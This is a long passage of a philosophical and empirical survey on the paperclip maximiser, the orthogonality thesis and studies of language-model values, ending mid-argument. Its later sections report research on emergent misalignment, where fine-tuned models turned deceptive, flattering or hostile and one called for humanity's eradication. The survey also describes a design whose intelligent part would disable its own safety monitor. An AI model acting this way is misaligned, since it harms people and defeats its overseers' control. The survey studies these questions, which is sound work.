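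The second agent would give up a billion clips made of asteroid iron for a single clip from Jupiter, even if no test on the finished clips could tell them apart. People sometimes value things for their origin too. A widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for a perfect copy, but she can explain why its history matters by pointing to her marriage. The second agent has no such explanation. The charge of irrationality is still slightly weaker against it than against the third agent, because origin sometimes matters to sensible people and the day of the week almost never does. In the Jupiter case, the first and second agents could carry out the same plan in the same way, and an observer would discover the difference only by offering them iron from somewhere else.

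The first agent treats clips made anywhere and at any time alike. It does distinguish clips from staples, but those objects themselves differ. A critic could object to how it treats borderline shapes. Suppose it counts a wire with three bends as a whole clip and a wire with slightly less than three as nothing. This resembles the man who halves his concern after twelve months. Like him, the agent could avoid the objection by making its concern fade gradually, in its case as the shape becomes less like a clip, but it would still turn Jupiter into clips.

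The objection goes no further because, as Chappell (2021) explains in *Parfit's Ethics*, a ban on arbitrary distinctions applies to combinations of desires. It rules out caring about pain on six days of the week but not on the seventh, but it does not rule out any single desire. The Tuesday-indifferent man could comply by ceasing to care about future agony on any day, though Chappell says this might only make him more consistently irrational. Likewise, the third agent could remove its fault by wanting Tuesday's clips as well, which would make it an ordinary paperclip maximiser.

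Some of Hume's followers could therefore accept the ban and still claim that any terminal value can be rational when combined with suitable other values. But accepting it would weaken their position, as would adopting Broome's rule about when two outcomes count as different. Calling Tuesday an arbitrary place to draw a line assumes that how much something hurts matters and the day of the week doesn't, and the man disagrees. A strict follower of Hume should let him disagree, and shouldn't call any of the three agents irrational.

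### Whether paperclips are worth wanting

To show that the first agent is irrational, a critic needs the stronger claim that paperclips are not worth wanting for their own sake. Parfit held that it is irrational to want something that is "in no respect worth desiring", and more irrational still to want something worth avoiding. His clearest example is someone who simply wants to be in great pain at some future time, and who will not enjoy it, learn from it or feel less guilty because of it. A less certain example is the urge some people feel to jump when they stand at the edge of a cliff, though they want neither to die nor to soar through the air.

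But Parfit thought some pointless-looking desires pass this test. He borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which someone wants there to be parsley on the moon only because they like the idea. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim" and not irrational, since the object of a desire that seems crazy may have aesthetic appeal. Someone charmed by the thought of a planet made of paperclips might pass by the same standard.

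The maximiser, however, is not charmed by anything, and it would give up everything else for paperclips. In the later essay *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit contrasts theories on which our desires give us reasons with theories on which facts about what is worth achieving do. He favours the second kind, on which the strength of a reason depends on how worthwhile the aim is, not on how much someone wants it. Desires still matter indirectly, because satisfying them may bring pleasure and frustrating them may bring distress. A person who would enjoy seeing Jupiter turned into paperclips therefore has some reason to make that happen, whereas a machine that feels nothing has none, even though its desire may be far stronger.

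Parfit's best-known argument that some things are worth wanting or avoiding, whatever anyone wants, is about agony. Chappell presents it as an objection to subjectivism, the view that all of a person's reasons for acting come from their desires. Parfit argues that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it. He concludes that subjectivism is false, because it implies that someone who does not care about future agony has no such reason.

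David Sobel tried to show that a subjectivist can accept that we have a reason now to avoid future agony. His principle is that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. A person in agony will want it to stop, which will give them a reason to stop it, so by Sobel's principle they already have a reason to help prevent it. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, objects that Sobel's defence is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves one's concerns, but the dispute is over whether future concerns should count now. Shemmer also gives a counterexample. If you knew that you would one day lose all your intellectual interests and care only about money, it would be odd to have to start saving for that later self, whose way of life doesn't attract you at all. Sobel's principle would also require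 the agent whose goal changes from clips to cups at the end of the year to start on the cups in advance.

The outcome of that argument does not affect the first agent, which will never want anything but clips and so has no other future concerns for Sobel's principle to carry back to the present. If the agony argument succeeds, it shows that at least one thing is worth avoiding, but not whether paperclips are worth wanting. Agony is also an unusually favourable example, because the person who feels it can tell what is wrong with it, whereas the maximiser has no comparable way to tell that its aim is empty.

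A critic could instead list the things worth wanting and point out that paperclips are not among them. Chappell's candidates include happiness, friendship, helping others, achievement and success in one's central life goals. The last two are awkward for the critic, because turning Jupiter into paperclips would be a huge achievement and would serve the maximiser's most central goal. The critic can answer that achieving a goal is valuable only when the goal is worth having, but the dispute is about whether this goal is worth having.

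Chappell has another argument, which does not depend on a list. If no one ever has a reason to want anything, he does not see how anyone could have a reason to take the means to what they want. He compares subjectivism to an irrigation system with no water. Hume could accept much of this, since he held that reason cannot justify any end, including human ones. On that view, the maximiser's aim is no worse supported than anyone else's, which is the result Parfit and Chappell find incredible.

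### The Kantian attempt to derive limits from agency

Followers of Immanuel Kant can criticise ends without claiming that values exist independently of anyone who values them. They hold that some values come with being an agent. *Objectivity and Truth* explains that, on this view, no coherent agent could value torture, because anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to respecting human dignity.

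Christine Korsgaard's version is the best known. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A creature that can reflect on its impulses needs a reason to act on one of them.
2. It can find a reason only by valuing itself under some description, such as a parent, a citizen or a friend.
3. It could give up any of these roles. What it can't give up is its need for some such role, which it has because it is a reflective agent. So in treating any role as a source of reasons, it treats its own reflective agency, which Korsgaard calls its humanity, as valuable.
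4. Reasons are public, in the sense that they can have a claim on anyone who understands them. So it must value humanity in others too.

If this argument works, a maximiser that turned people into paperclips would be irrational by a standard it had accepted simply by acting for reasons. But both later steps are open to doubt. A maximiser need not think that paperclips matter because it has chosen them, or because wanting them is part of who it is. It may think they matter in themselves and regard itself as a useful machine for making them, in which case it would accept being replaced by something that made more. The fourth step is doubtful because a maximiser can understand that a human has a reason to stay alive and treat this only as a fact about how humans will behave.

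Street's reply is more general. She argues that no substantive values follow merely from being a valuer, because a further value can be tested only against particular things someone already values. If we set aside everything an agent cares about, we have no standard left for working out what it is committed to merely as an agent. The philosopher David Enoch instead asks why anyone should care about being an agent. Even if Korsgaard is right about what agency requires, a creature could do everything else agents do without meeting that requirement, and count as a "shmagent" instead. A maximiser would be content to be a shmagent if that meant making more clips.

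Even if all these replies failed, Korsgaard's conclusion is about how persons are treated, and there are no persons on Jupiter. A maximiser that turned Jupiter into paperclips, but would stop if people were in the way, would not violate any requirement to respect humanity. If it would not stop, its fault would be that unwillingness rather than its desire for paperclips. So the Kantian argument, if sound, is an objection to a maximiser that consumes the Earth, but not to the aim of making paperclips.

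### Irrational or wrong

Many people who call the maximiser irrational may be more confident that its actions are wrong than that it is irrational. Parfit distinguished these criticisms. He wrote that someone with no concern for other people is deplorable but may not be irrational, whereas a man who cares only about people within a mile of him is irrational, though he does more good.

Street needs the same distinction for her hardest case, an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing children. Her view implies that he has reason to torture them. *Objectivity and Truth* gives four replies to make this easier to accept. First, probably no actual human being meets the strict conditions for such coherence. Second, his having these reasons would probably seem less counterintuitive if we imagined him in full detail. Third, his reasons are not ours, so we can still condemn him. Fourth, we would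 be within our rights to stop him. A reader's comment on a post by exapologist (2013), *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, adds that Street separates moral reasons from what a person has reason to do overall. Caligula may be acting immorally even though his own values give him no reason to stop. The third and fourth replies and this distinction apply to a maximiser that consumes the Earth. They are less useful against one that converts only Jupiter, because nobody needs protection in that case.

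Yudkowsky argues from the meaning of "should" that the maximiser does what it should not but is not irrational. He holds that the word, in human speech, refers to a standard fixed by human values such as life, happiness, freedom and friendship. On this view it works rather like "prime". Creatures that liked to arrange stones in heaps of nine would agree with us about which numbers are prime but have no interest in primes. Similarly, the maximiser has no false belief about what it should do. If it understood the word and someone asked whether it should turn the Earth into paperclips, it would correctly answer no, and then carry on.

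The standard does not change when people's wants change. If a drug made everyone on Earth want paperclips, they still should not turn the planet into paperclips, because "should" here refers to the values people have now. This avoids one unattractive feature of simpler views, which tie right and wrong to whatever people happen to want. Human beings may not share enough values to fix a single standard, though. A maximiser could also have its own word, with its meaning fixed by paperclips, and everything humans do would be a failure by that word's standard. Yudkowsky can agree that such a word is possible and say that it doesn't mean "should", but then only our own values favour our word over the maximiser's.

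On a more relativist view, each agent is right by its own standard. The maximiser should make paperclips by its standard but not by ours, and there is no further standard for deciding between them. Relativists and Yudkowsky agree about nearly everything else. Both hold that evidence and logic would not change the maximiser's goal, and that humans have every reason to stop it from consuming the Earth. But Yudkowsky says that "it should make paperclips" is never true, while relativists say it is true when the maximiser says it.

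Realists hold that there is a further standard, which does not depend on what anyone values. Chappell, in *Knowing What Matters*, grants that Tuesday-indifferent agents could be perfectly sincere and find the rest of us bizarre for thinking that Tuesday pain matters, but realists claim that there is still a fact about which of us is right. Street challenges them to explain how we could know it. She argues that evolution shaped human values for reasons unrelated to such facts, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched. Realists can answer that this assumes all coherent sets of values are about equally likely to be correct, and that they need not start from that assumption. They may instead start by treating "agony is bad" as much more likely to be true than "paperclips are good". A maximiser could start by treating the second claim as much more likely, and realists can only reply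 that it would be wrong to do so.

These views also differ over the pure Jupiter case, where nobody is harmed and nobody minds. The relativist says that the maximiser should convert the planet by its own standard, and that by ours it hardly matters. On Yudkowsky's view, the answer depends on what humans value. If they value the existence of planets nobody will ever look at, the maximiser destroys something it should have kept. If they don't, converting Jupiter is pointless but no worse than leaving it alone. A realist who shares Parfit's view of reasons would say that the maximiser does no wrong, but has no reason to convert the planet and is open to rational criticism for wanting to.

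### Values that leave us cold

The realist's extra standard may not give people what they hoped for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether the things we should do could hold no appeal for us, even if we understood everything. On some versions of realism, they could. For example, the thing most worth doing might be to make as much helium as possible, and people might find no flaw in the proof of this and still not care about helium. Carlsmith compares them to a species of sociopaths, who know what matters and are indifferent to it. Jupiter would then be worth far more left as it is than turned into paperclips, because it already contains a great deal of helium.

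We usually imagine telling the maximiser that happiness matters and paperclips don't, and finding that it doesn't care. If realism of this kind is true, we could be the ones who don't care about what matters, and it is not obvious that we would then be irrational. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a similar point against the philosopher Timothy Williamson. He argues that even if there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, and we know many of them, that knowledge does not settle what to do. A person could accept that they ought to make helium and still ask whether to make any.

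Carlsmith describes another kind of realism, on which anyone who fully understood what was good would be drawn to it. This implies that the maximiser would lose interest in paperclips if it understood enough, and some people expect a superintelligence to discover moral truth for this reason. Carlsmith finds this view attractive but hard to make sense of, because it requires facts that can change an agent's motives whatever it wanted beforehand. Hume argued that no fact can do this.

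The third view Carlsmith considers is that what someone should do depends on what they would care about if they understood everything. This rules out alienation of the helium kind, because after full reflection you would care about whatever you should do. If a maximiser's goal survived that reflection, the view would imply, as relativism does, that it should turn Jupiter into paperclips. Humans could still bargain with the maximiser, deceive it or fight it, but they could not truthfully tell it that it was mistaken about its own reasons. Carlsmith counts this as a real loss.

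## What the examples show about intelligence and goals

Philosophers who disagree about whether the maximiser is making a mistake can still agree that such a mind could exist. Both thought experiments assume that great skill and an absurd aim can go together. If they can't, the idea of a maximiser is incoherent, and we can learn little about rationality from our reactions to it.

### The thesis and Hume's view of reason

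Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this assumption the orthogonality thesis and gave it its usual wording: "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, as on a graph, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. In principle, he writes, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". His examples of possible minds include one that only counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that only maximises paperclips.

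"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. It is close to instrumental rationality and does not include good judgement about what to aim for. (The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a machine clever enough to be dangerous could also question its goals.) With this narrow definition, Bostrom can stay out of the dispute about future Tuesdays. Parfit's man may be irrational, but he is intelligent in this sense because he can plan his operations flawlessly. Someone who shares Parfit's standard can therefore accept the thesis and still call the maximiser irrational, so a follower of Hume cannot use the thesis to show that the maximiser's aim is beyond criticism.

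Hume's claim that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support the thesis by blocking an objection to it. The objection is that a very intelligent agent would come to believe that certain things are good, and that these beliefs would move it to pursue them. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume, and describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate:

- The agent might have other desires that are strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do.
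- High intelligence might not lead an agent to the beliefs that motivate.
- A machine might be so unlike us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, and still steer the world towards a goal.

An overriding desire for paperclips is the easiest of these to imagine, but a machine that also felt a faint pull towards kindness wouldn't quite be a paperclip maximiser, because it would choose the kinder of two plans that made equally many paperclips. It is harder to believe that a very intelligent machine would never acquire beliefs about what is good, since it would need to know what people think is good in order to predict them. The answer must be that beliefs about what people think is good are beliefs about people, which a machine can hold without caring about what is good.

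Two defences of the thesis differ on how much it rules out. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work that covered AI safety, says the thesis contradicts the kind of moral realism on which anyone who understood what was good would be drawn to it. A supporter of that view could reply that the maximiser never truly understands what is right, even if it perfectly predicts what people will say is right, but the entry dismisses this as an evasion. Bostrom allows something very similar, saying that even if moral facts move anyone who fully grasps them, an excellent planner might lack the faculty for grasping them. Both accounts would predict the same behaviour from the maximiser, but if Bostrom's suggestion is right, the machine lacks something that a fully rational agent would have.

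### Three versions of the thesis

The possibility version of the orthogonality thesis claims only that highly intelligent agents with odd goals can exist. One workable design for a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would be enough to make the claim true for that goal, even if the machine filled a galaxy or needed ten times as much computing power as a kinder machine with the same abilities.

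The no-extra-difficulty version, which Arbital calls the strong form, is the claim that an agent can want an outcome for its own sake without being any more complicated, wasteful or defective than the difficulty of producing that outcome requires. Suppose a maximiser could stay devoted to paperclips only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot also made it worse at physics. The no-extra-difficulty version would then be false, though the possibility version might still be true. The no-extra-difficulty version would also be false if a maximiser had special trouble keeping its goal or building successors that shared it.

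The every-environment version claims that any pairing of intelligence and goal is stable in any environment. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, who also call their version "strong", argue against it with cases in which an agent does better by changing its goal. A single environment that made one goal unstable would refute this version, but not the other two, which do not claim that a maximiser would remain a maximiser in every environment.

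### The alien who pays for paperclips

The main argument in Arbital's entry begins with people rather than machines. In outline:

1. If an alien credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people could work out how to make a great many.
2. They would do this by estimating how many clips various plans would yield, and searching for a plan that yields a lot.
3. These are questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on why anyone asks.
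4. So an agent could plan just as well if nobody paid it and it wanted the clips for their own sake.

The first step is true of paperclips but not of every goal. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, however much the alien offered. Nor could anyone earn a reward for getting the whole universe's quantum state to give zero as often as possible when run through SHA-512, a standard scrambling function. That goal is consistent, but no one has any idea how to pursue it. The thesis covers only goals that someone could make progress on. If the alien paid for clips made from Jupiter and nobody could find a way to fuse enough hydrogen into iron, a maximiser would be stuck for the same reason, not because it wanted clips for their own sake.

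The second step may seem to leave out much of what successful people do, such as eating, making allies and studying subjects unrelated to stationery. A critic might say that an agent without curiosity would never study electromagnetism and would fall behind agents that did. Arbital's answer is that the critic has described a better way of making clips, which a capable maximiser could also think of. Curiosity is useful partly because nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful, but a maximiser could understand that too and adopt a policy of investigating whatever surprised it.

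The third step relies on Hume's separation of facts from values. You can find out how many clips a plan would yield without deciding whether clips are any good, just as you can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether you ought to go outside. The reason for asking does matter in two cases. Someone who wants the money might find it easier to fool the alien's counting device than to make clips, so the comparison works only if the alien cannot be fooled. A paid worker who is unsure whether a plastic clip counts can ask the alien, whereas a maximiser has nobody to ask.

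A reader's comment under the Arbital entry develops this second difficulty. Much as Henson did, the reader asks whether a maximiser might loosen its idea of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. The reader also mentions a machine built to maximise phlogiston, a substance that early chemists wrongly believed burning things give off. That machine would have to reinterpret its goal or have nothing to do. A maximiser whose goal specifies a shape and a material avoids both difficulties.

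The last step is the weakest. The alien's paid workers bring to the job their curiosity, fears, ambition and a lifetime's sense of what matters. The example shows that a mind with many wants can plan for paperclips, but not that it would plan as well if all but one of those wants were removed. Similarly, a good translator can translate a dull contract because she needs the fee, but it doesn't follow that she could have learned to translate without being interested in anything people say.

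In *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis aimed at philosophers, Stuart Armstrong describes a design that would avoid this problem. People will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and the threat does not make them less intelligent. Armstrong's design builds a similar threat into a single machine. One part is intelligent and wants above all to survive. The other is a simple monitor that erases the intelligent part if paperclips are not being made. The machine as a whole makes paperclips, and the intelligent part can keep every motive that its intelligence depends on.

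But the intelligent part still wants to survive, and would disable the monitor if it could. This makes it more like the alien's workers than a maximiser. Armstrong adds that a human-like mind in this position would soon adopt the goal as its own, and would then no longer need the monitor. People do sometimes come to love work they began under pressure, but ceasing to want anything else is a much bigger change, and he gives no example of it.

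Some doubts about the last step concern whether certain goals would take more resources to pursue, rather than whether a mind could pursue them at all. In the comments under the Arbital entry, a participant whom others call Paul objects to the suggestion that the thesis is 99 per cent certain, and gives several reasons why goals might differ in this way. A powerful mind might contain many internal processes, some of which tend to crowd out the rest. A mind devoted to paperclips would have to keep these under control, while a mind that only wanted to expand its own influence could let them spread. A machine might also naturally pursue certain sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, so that directing it towards objects in the outside world would use up a fixed share of its resources. Finally, complex goals might take more work to apply than simple ones.

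Paul also estimates how much such a handicap would matter. If two projects compete and the productivity of each varies at random, typically by a factor of about two, a project with a 5 per cent handicap would still have about a 48 per cent chance of coming out ahead. That handicap would refute a strict reading of the no-extra-difficulty version but would hardly affect the warning about maximisers. Paul also thinks human values are much more likely to lose out than paperclips. His doubts are therefore no reason to hope that intelligence makes a mind kind.

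The argument from the alien's offer therefore gives good reason to accept the possibility version. It supports the no-extra-difficulty version less well, because it doesn't show that a mind that wants only one thing would plan as efficiently as the people the alien pays.

### Goals that the thesis leaves out

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be an idiot won't stay clever for long, and it's hard to see how it could have become clever in the first place. The same is true of an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot. Other goals are too complex for any agent to use. If a goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if the agent needed five years to consult it each time, the agent could hardly act.

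Under his restricted thesis, which excludes both kinds of goal, "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are simple enough to use and do not refer to the agent's intelligence. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not whether an agent could move from one to another. Only the claim about high intelligence needs a defence, since anyone can make a clever agent less efficient.

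Neither exclusion rules out the paperclip maximiser, because a description of a paperclip fits on a page and does not mention anyone's intelligence. The exclusion for complexity does restrict how a maximiser could keep count. Inspecting all 1.9 × 10³⁰ clips made from Jupiter before each decision would take about 60 trillion years at a billion clips a second, so it would have to estimate the total.

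To show that such agents can exist, Armstrong begins with AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. He says that it pursues any utility function it is given better than any other agent could. No computer can run AIXI, and computable versions need enormous resources. According to Arbital, one of these versions, AIXI-tl, can care only about its own sensory data, and adapting it to care about objects in the world would not be easy. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, an agent that cared only about a camera's output would be content with a forged picture of Jupiter converted into paperclips. Researchers have written down other designs that accept any utility function, but the latest one in the Arbital entry, from early 2017, would take impossibly long to run on any large problem.

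Armstrong then imagines an AIXI-like agent that wants paperclips and has all the resources it needs. The agent tries to design a smaller machine to make them in our world. If it can succeed, an efficient paperclip maximiser can exist. Anyone who denies that one can exist must say that this agent would fail, that a human society with a million years and every incentive would also fail, and that no possible course of evolution or training could produce one.

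As Armstrong acknowledges, these denials all follow from the single claim that no efficient agent can have that goal. Someone who believed this would expect every attempt to fail, just as someone who thinks perpetual motion is impossible expects every inventor to fail, however rich or patient. The thought experiment therefore shows how bold the denial is but gives no separate evidence against it. It does shift the burden to the critic, who now has to name a goal and explain what would defeat so many different attempts.

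### Possible minds and likely ones

An agent can be possible without being likely. If one feasible design in a trillion were a paperclip maximiser, the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis would be true of paperclips, but the chance of anyone building that design would still depend on how people build machines. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the superintelligence.

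One argument for the thesis is based on the number of possible minds. If a million binary digits describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of a million possible minds. According to Arbital, the claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true, while the claim that none does has that many chances to be false. This is a useful corrective for anyone who expects every AI to resemble a person, but a large number of candidates doesn't guarantee that one of them qualifies. A reader points out in the comments that there are infinitely many whole numbers, and none can be written as a product of primes in two different ways. Arbital also considers minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and allows that they might exist but be weak or hard to specify.

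Bostrom separately claims that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This would make maximisers more likely, but how far the claim holds depends on how developers work. A programmer who had to write out the goal by hand would find paperclips much easier to specify than justice. Developers who train a model on a vast amount of human writing are in a different position, because the model learns a great deal about what people care about before anyone gives it a task.

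People might also be unable to build some possible minds. Armstrong separates two versions of this idea. Under incompleteness, no superintelligence we built could have certain goals. Under convergence, all our superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals, perhaps the morally right ones. He considers convergence very unlikely. Builders who knew of such a tendency would try to prevent it, because a machine with goals they hadn't intended would not do what they wanted, and convergence would occur only if all of them failed. He also asks why machines that missed their intended goals should all end up with the same few, when accidents and bad programming could just as well give them very different ones.

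The argument from builders' resistance is only as strong as the builders' ability to control what they build. The point about scattering is better, and it also suggests how a goal as odd as paperclips might arise by accident. We can't estimate from either how probable a maximiser is, and anyone who uses one as a warning needs at least a rough estimate.

### Whether intelligence brings values with it

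Francis Heylighen, who works on evolution and cybernetics at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, rejects the separation of intelligence from values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that the two evolved together because both serve survival. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that it will make the animal ill. He describes values as filters that select what deserves attention. Eyes, for example, pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the background.

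A mind without such filters would face what Heylighen calls the frame problem, which is that nobody can examine every sequence of events that might matter. Chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far less tidy, and a maximiser that tried to list every possible obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust, burrowing rodents and much else. It would also have to consider how its precautions interacted, since replacing wood with metal to stop the termites would mean more rust. He concludes that an agent which judged everything by one utility function could never be very intelligent.

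The obvious reply is that a filter can be a means to an end. Chess programs play very well without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. They estimate how promising positions are and ignore most sequences, and those estimates all serve the single aim of winning. A maximiser could estimate in the same way which events threatened its output of clips. Arbital's point about curiosity applies here too. If attending to rust and termites leads to more clips, an agent that wants clips has a reason to attend to them. An agent that wanted only human happiness would face the same vast number of possibilities, so the frame problem is not an objection to paperclips in particular as a goal.

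Heylighen anticipates part of this when he says that rules of thumb tend to work only in the area they came from, and that an agent needs many separate values to cope with an open-ended world. The alien's workers would know which obstacles to worry about, but partly because they are human beings with human fears and interests. The last step of the argument from the alien's offer has the same gap. A mind with one terminal value might therefore be less capable than a mind with many. That would refute the no-extra-difficulty version, but Heylighen does not show that the loss of capability would be large or that no design could avoid it.

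His account of how animals evolved intelligence supports less than it may seem to, because engineers may produce intelligence in another way. Even in animals, an ability can serve ends unrelated to why it evolved, as when someone spends an evening on chess problems.

Heylighen also argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. They learn facts and values together from human writing, and they answer by choosing a plausible continuation of the text so far. If someone asked one to design a system that maximised paperclip production, he says, there is zero probability that it would suggest using human flesh as raw material. However, a model that designs a paperclip factory on request is not itself a maximiser. The claim also describes only what such models do by default, so it bears on how likely a maximiser is, not on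 whether one is possible.

### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can measure whether goals and capability vary independently in current models. A direct test would train equally capable models towards different goals, and models of different capability towards the same goal. Most of the evidence so far comes instead from studies that survey models' preferences or retrain a model and record what changes.

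Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, surveyed 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then repeatedly gave each model two of these and asked which it preferred, swapping the order to cancel any habit of picking the first. Because the answers varied, they treated the utility of each event as a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability of preferring x to y is then

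P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a standardised difference into a probability. For example, if x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The better one set of curves predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of events produced circular preferences. The larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility and valuing situations by what they were likely to lead to. This is some evidence that they distinguish means from ends. The models also had some preferences that no developer is likely to have chosen. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

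Mazeika and colleagues also found that the more capable models had more similar utilities. They suspect that the cause is overlapping training data. If the best-read people in a town had all borrowed from one library, their similar opinions would not show that reading leads everyone to those opinions. The finding does not refute the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis, which concerns every way of building a model, because it covers only models that companies have built in similar ways.

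Later surveys only partly agree. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that highly capable models cluster around a single extreme type of value profile, while smaller models scatter across three types. The clustering is less clear when measured by distance from the human average, where the capable models range from 0.536 to 1.505, a wider range than the smaller models' 0.410 to 1.146. Greater capability does not reliably bring a model closer to human values on either measure.

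*Incoherent Values?* (2026) found no support for the claim that coherence rises with capability. It tested 16 models on questions in which some feature changed step by step, and checked whether each model's preferences moved in one direction. On average, they did so without any reversal in 58.1 per cent of cases. With extended reasoning switched off, the figure was 25.3 per cent for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54.1 per cent for the middle one and 41.3 per cent for the largest. The test is strict, because one small reversal counts as a failure. Curves that never reverse still fitted the answers well on average. Developers also often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

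All these surveys record what models say they prefer. A model that picks the parrot may want a parrot, or it may be continuing the text as a person who liked parrots would. Mazeika and colleagues looked for further evidence by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option they had given the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That suggests a loose link between the measured preferences and the models' other answers, but those answers are also only what the models said.

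Retraining studies come closer to testing independence, because they compare a model with an altered version of itself. Jan Betley and colleagues found that after they trained GPT-4o only to write insecure computer code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, some of which called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It is also evidence against Heylighen's confidence that the ethical values a model absorbs from human text will always guide its answers.

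To find out how far such changes are separate from a loss of ability, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, retrained eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, on questions outside the subject of the training. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

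Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaved in 20 per cent of its answers before retraining and 60 per cent afterwards would score 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Separate tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions measured capability. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour (Δ) | Change in capability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
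|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Four models behaved markedly worse while their capability scores moved by less than two points. For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these hardly changed. So the worse behaviour came from the content of the answers, not from retraining itself. This is what we would expect if behaviour can change without much change in ability. However, the separation is incomplete, because the same four models gave fewer coherent answers after retraining, and the researchers scored only the coherent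 ones. They also trained each combination only once, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the results.

Bad behaviour also need not reflect a terminal value. A model that invents facts may have lost knowledge rather than gained a new aim, and none of these models developed a single overriding goal. Training on one narrow fault changed several unrelated kinds of behaviour at once, which suggests that current methods cannot easily change one disposition without changing others. This complicates the idea that goals can vary freely. One explanation, which other researchers dispute, is that the training strengthens a general "misaligned persona" that the model already contains. If so, Heylighen is right that these models acquire values in bundles from human writing, but some of those bundles are bad.

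Studies disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity across 12 open models. Only two of them were consistently misaligned, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest model in the table above has 70 billion. The different size ranges may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because six of those smaller models shifted by about 0.2 or more.

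*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early prevented the misalignment and preserved more than 90 per cent of task performance. A developer could therefore produce two versions of one model that are similarly skilled at the task but behave differently elsewhere. This is a small, local instance of the independence the thesis describes, in a system that may have no terminal values.

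## Whether more knowledge or reflection would change the goal

Even if a paperclip maximiser is possible, it might stop wanting paperclips as it learned more about the world, much as people outgrow what they wanted as children. If every sufficiently intelligent mind would abandon such a goal, the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis would be false at the highest levels of intelligence. Critics have given four arguments for expecting this change, based on what it takes to understand suffering, the discovery of moral truths, the meaning of "intelligence", and the vagueness of most goals.

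### Whether a mind could understand suffering and not care

*Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, illustrates rational choice with Jane, a woman choosing a hamburger. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to phase out involuntary suffering, objected in the comments that Jane is irrational because she ignores a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. He contrasted her with Jill, who weighs all preferences by their strength, whoever has them. His comments are collected in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014).

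Pearce compares this with prudence. Jill cannot feel today what she will want when she is old, but that is no reason to spend her pension savings now. She cannot feel what a cow wants either. Pearce thinks that in both cases she would be wrong to treat a limit on what she can feel as a fact about what matters. He regards each person's sense of being at the centre of the world as an illusion that evolved because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes.

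Applied to the paperclip maximiser, his argument is roughly this:

1. An agent that knew all the facts would know what agony is like from the inside.
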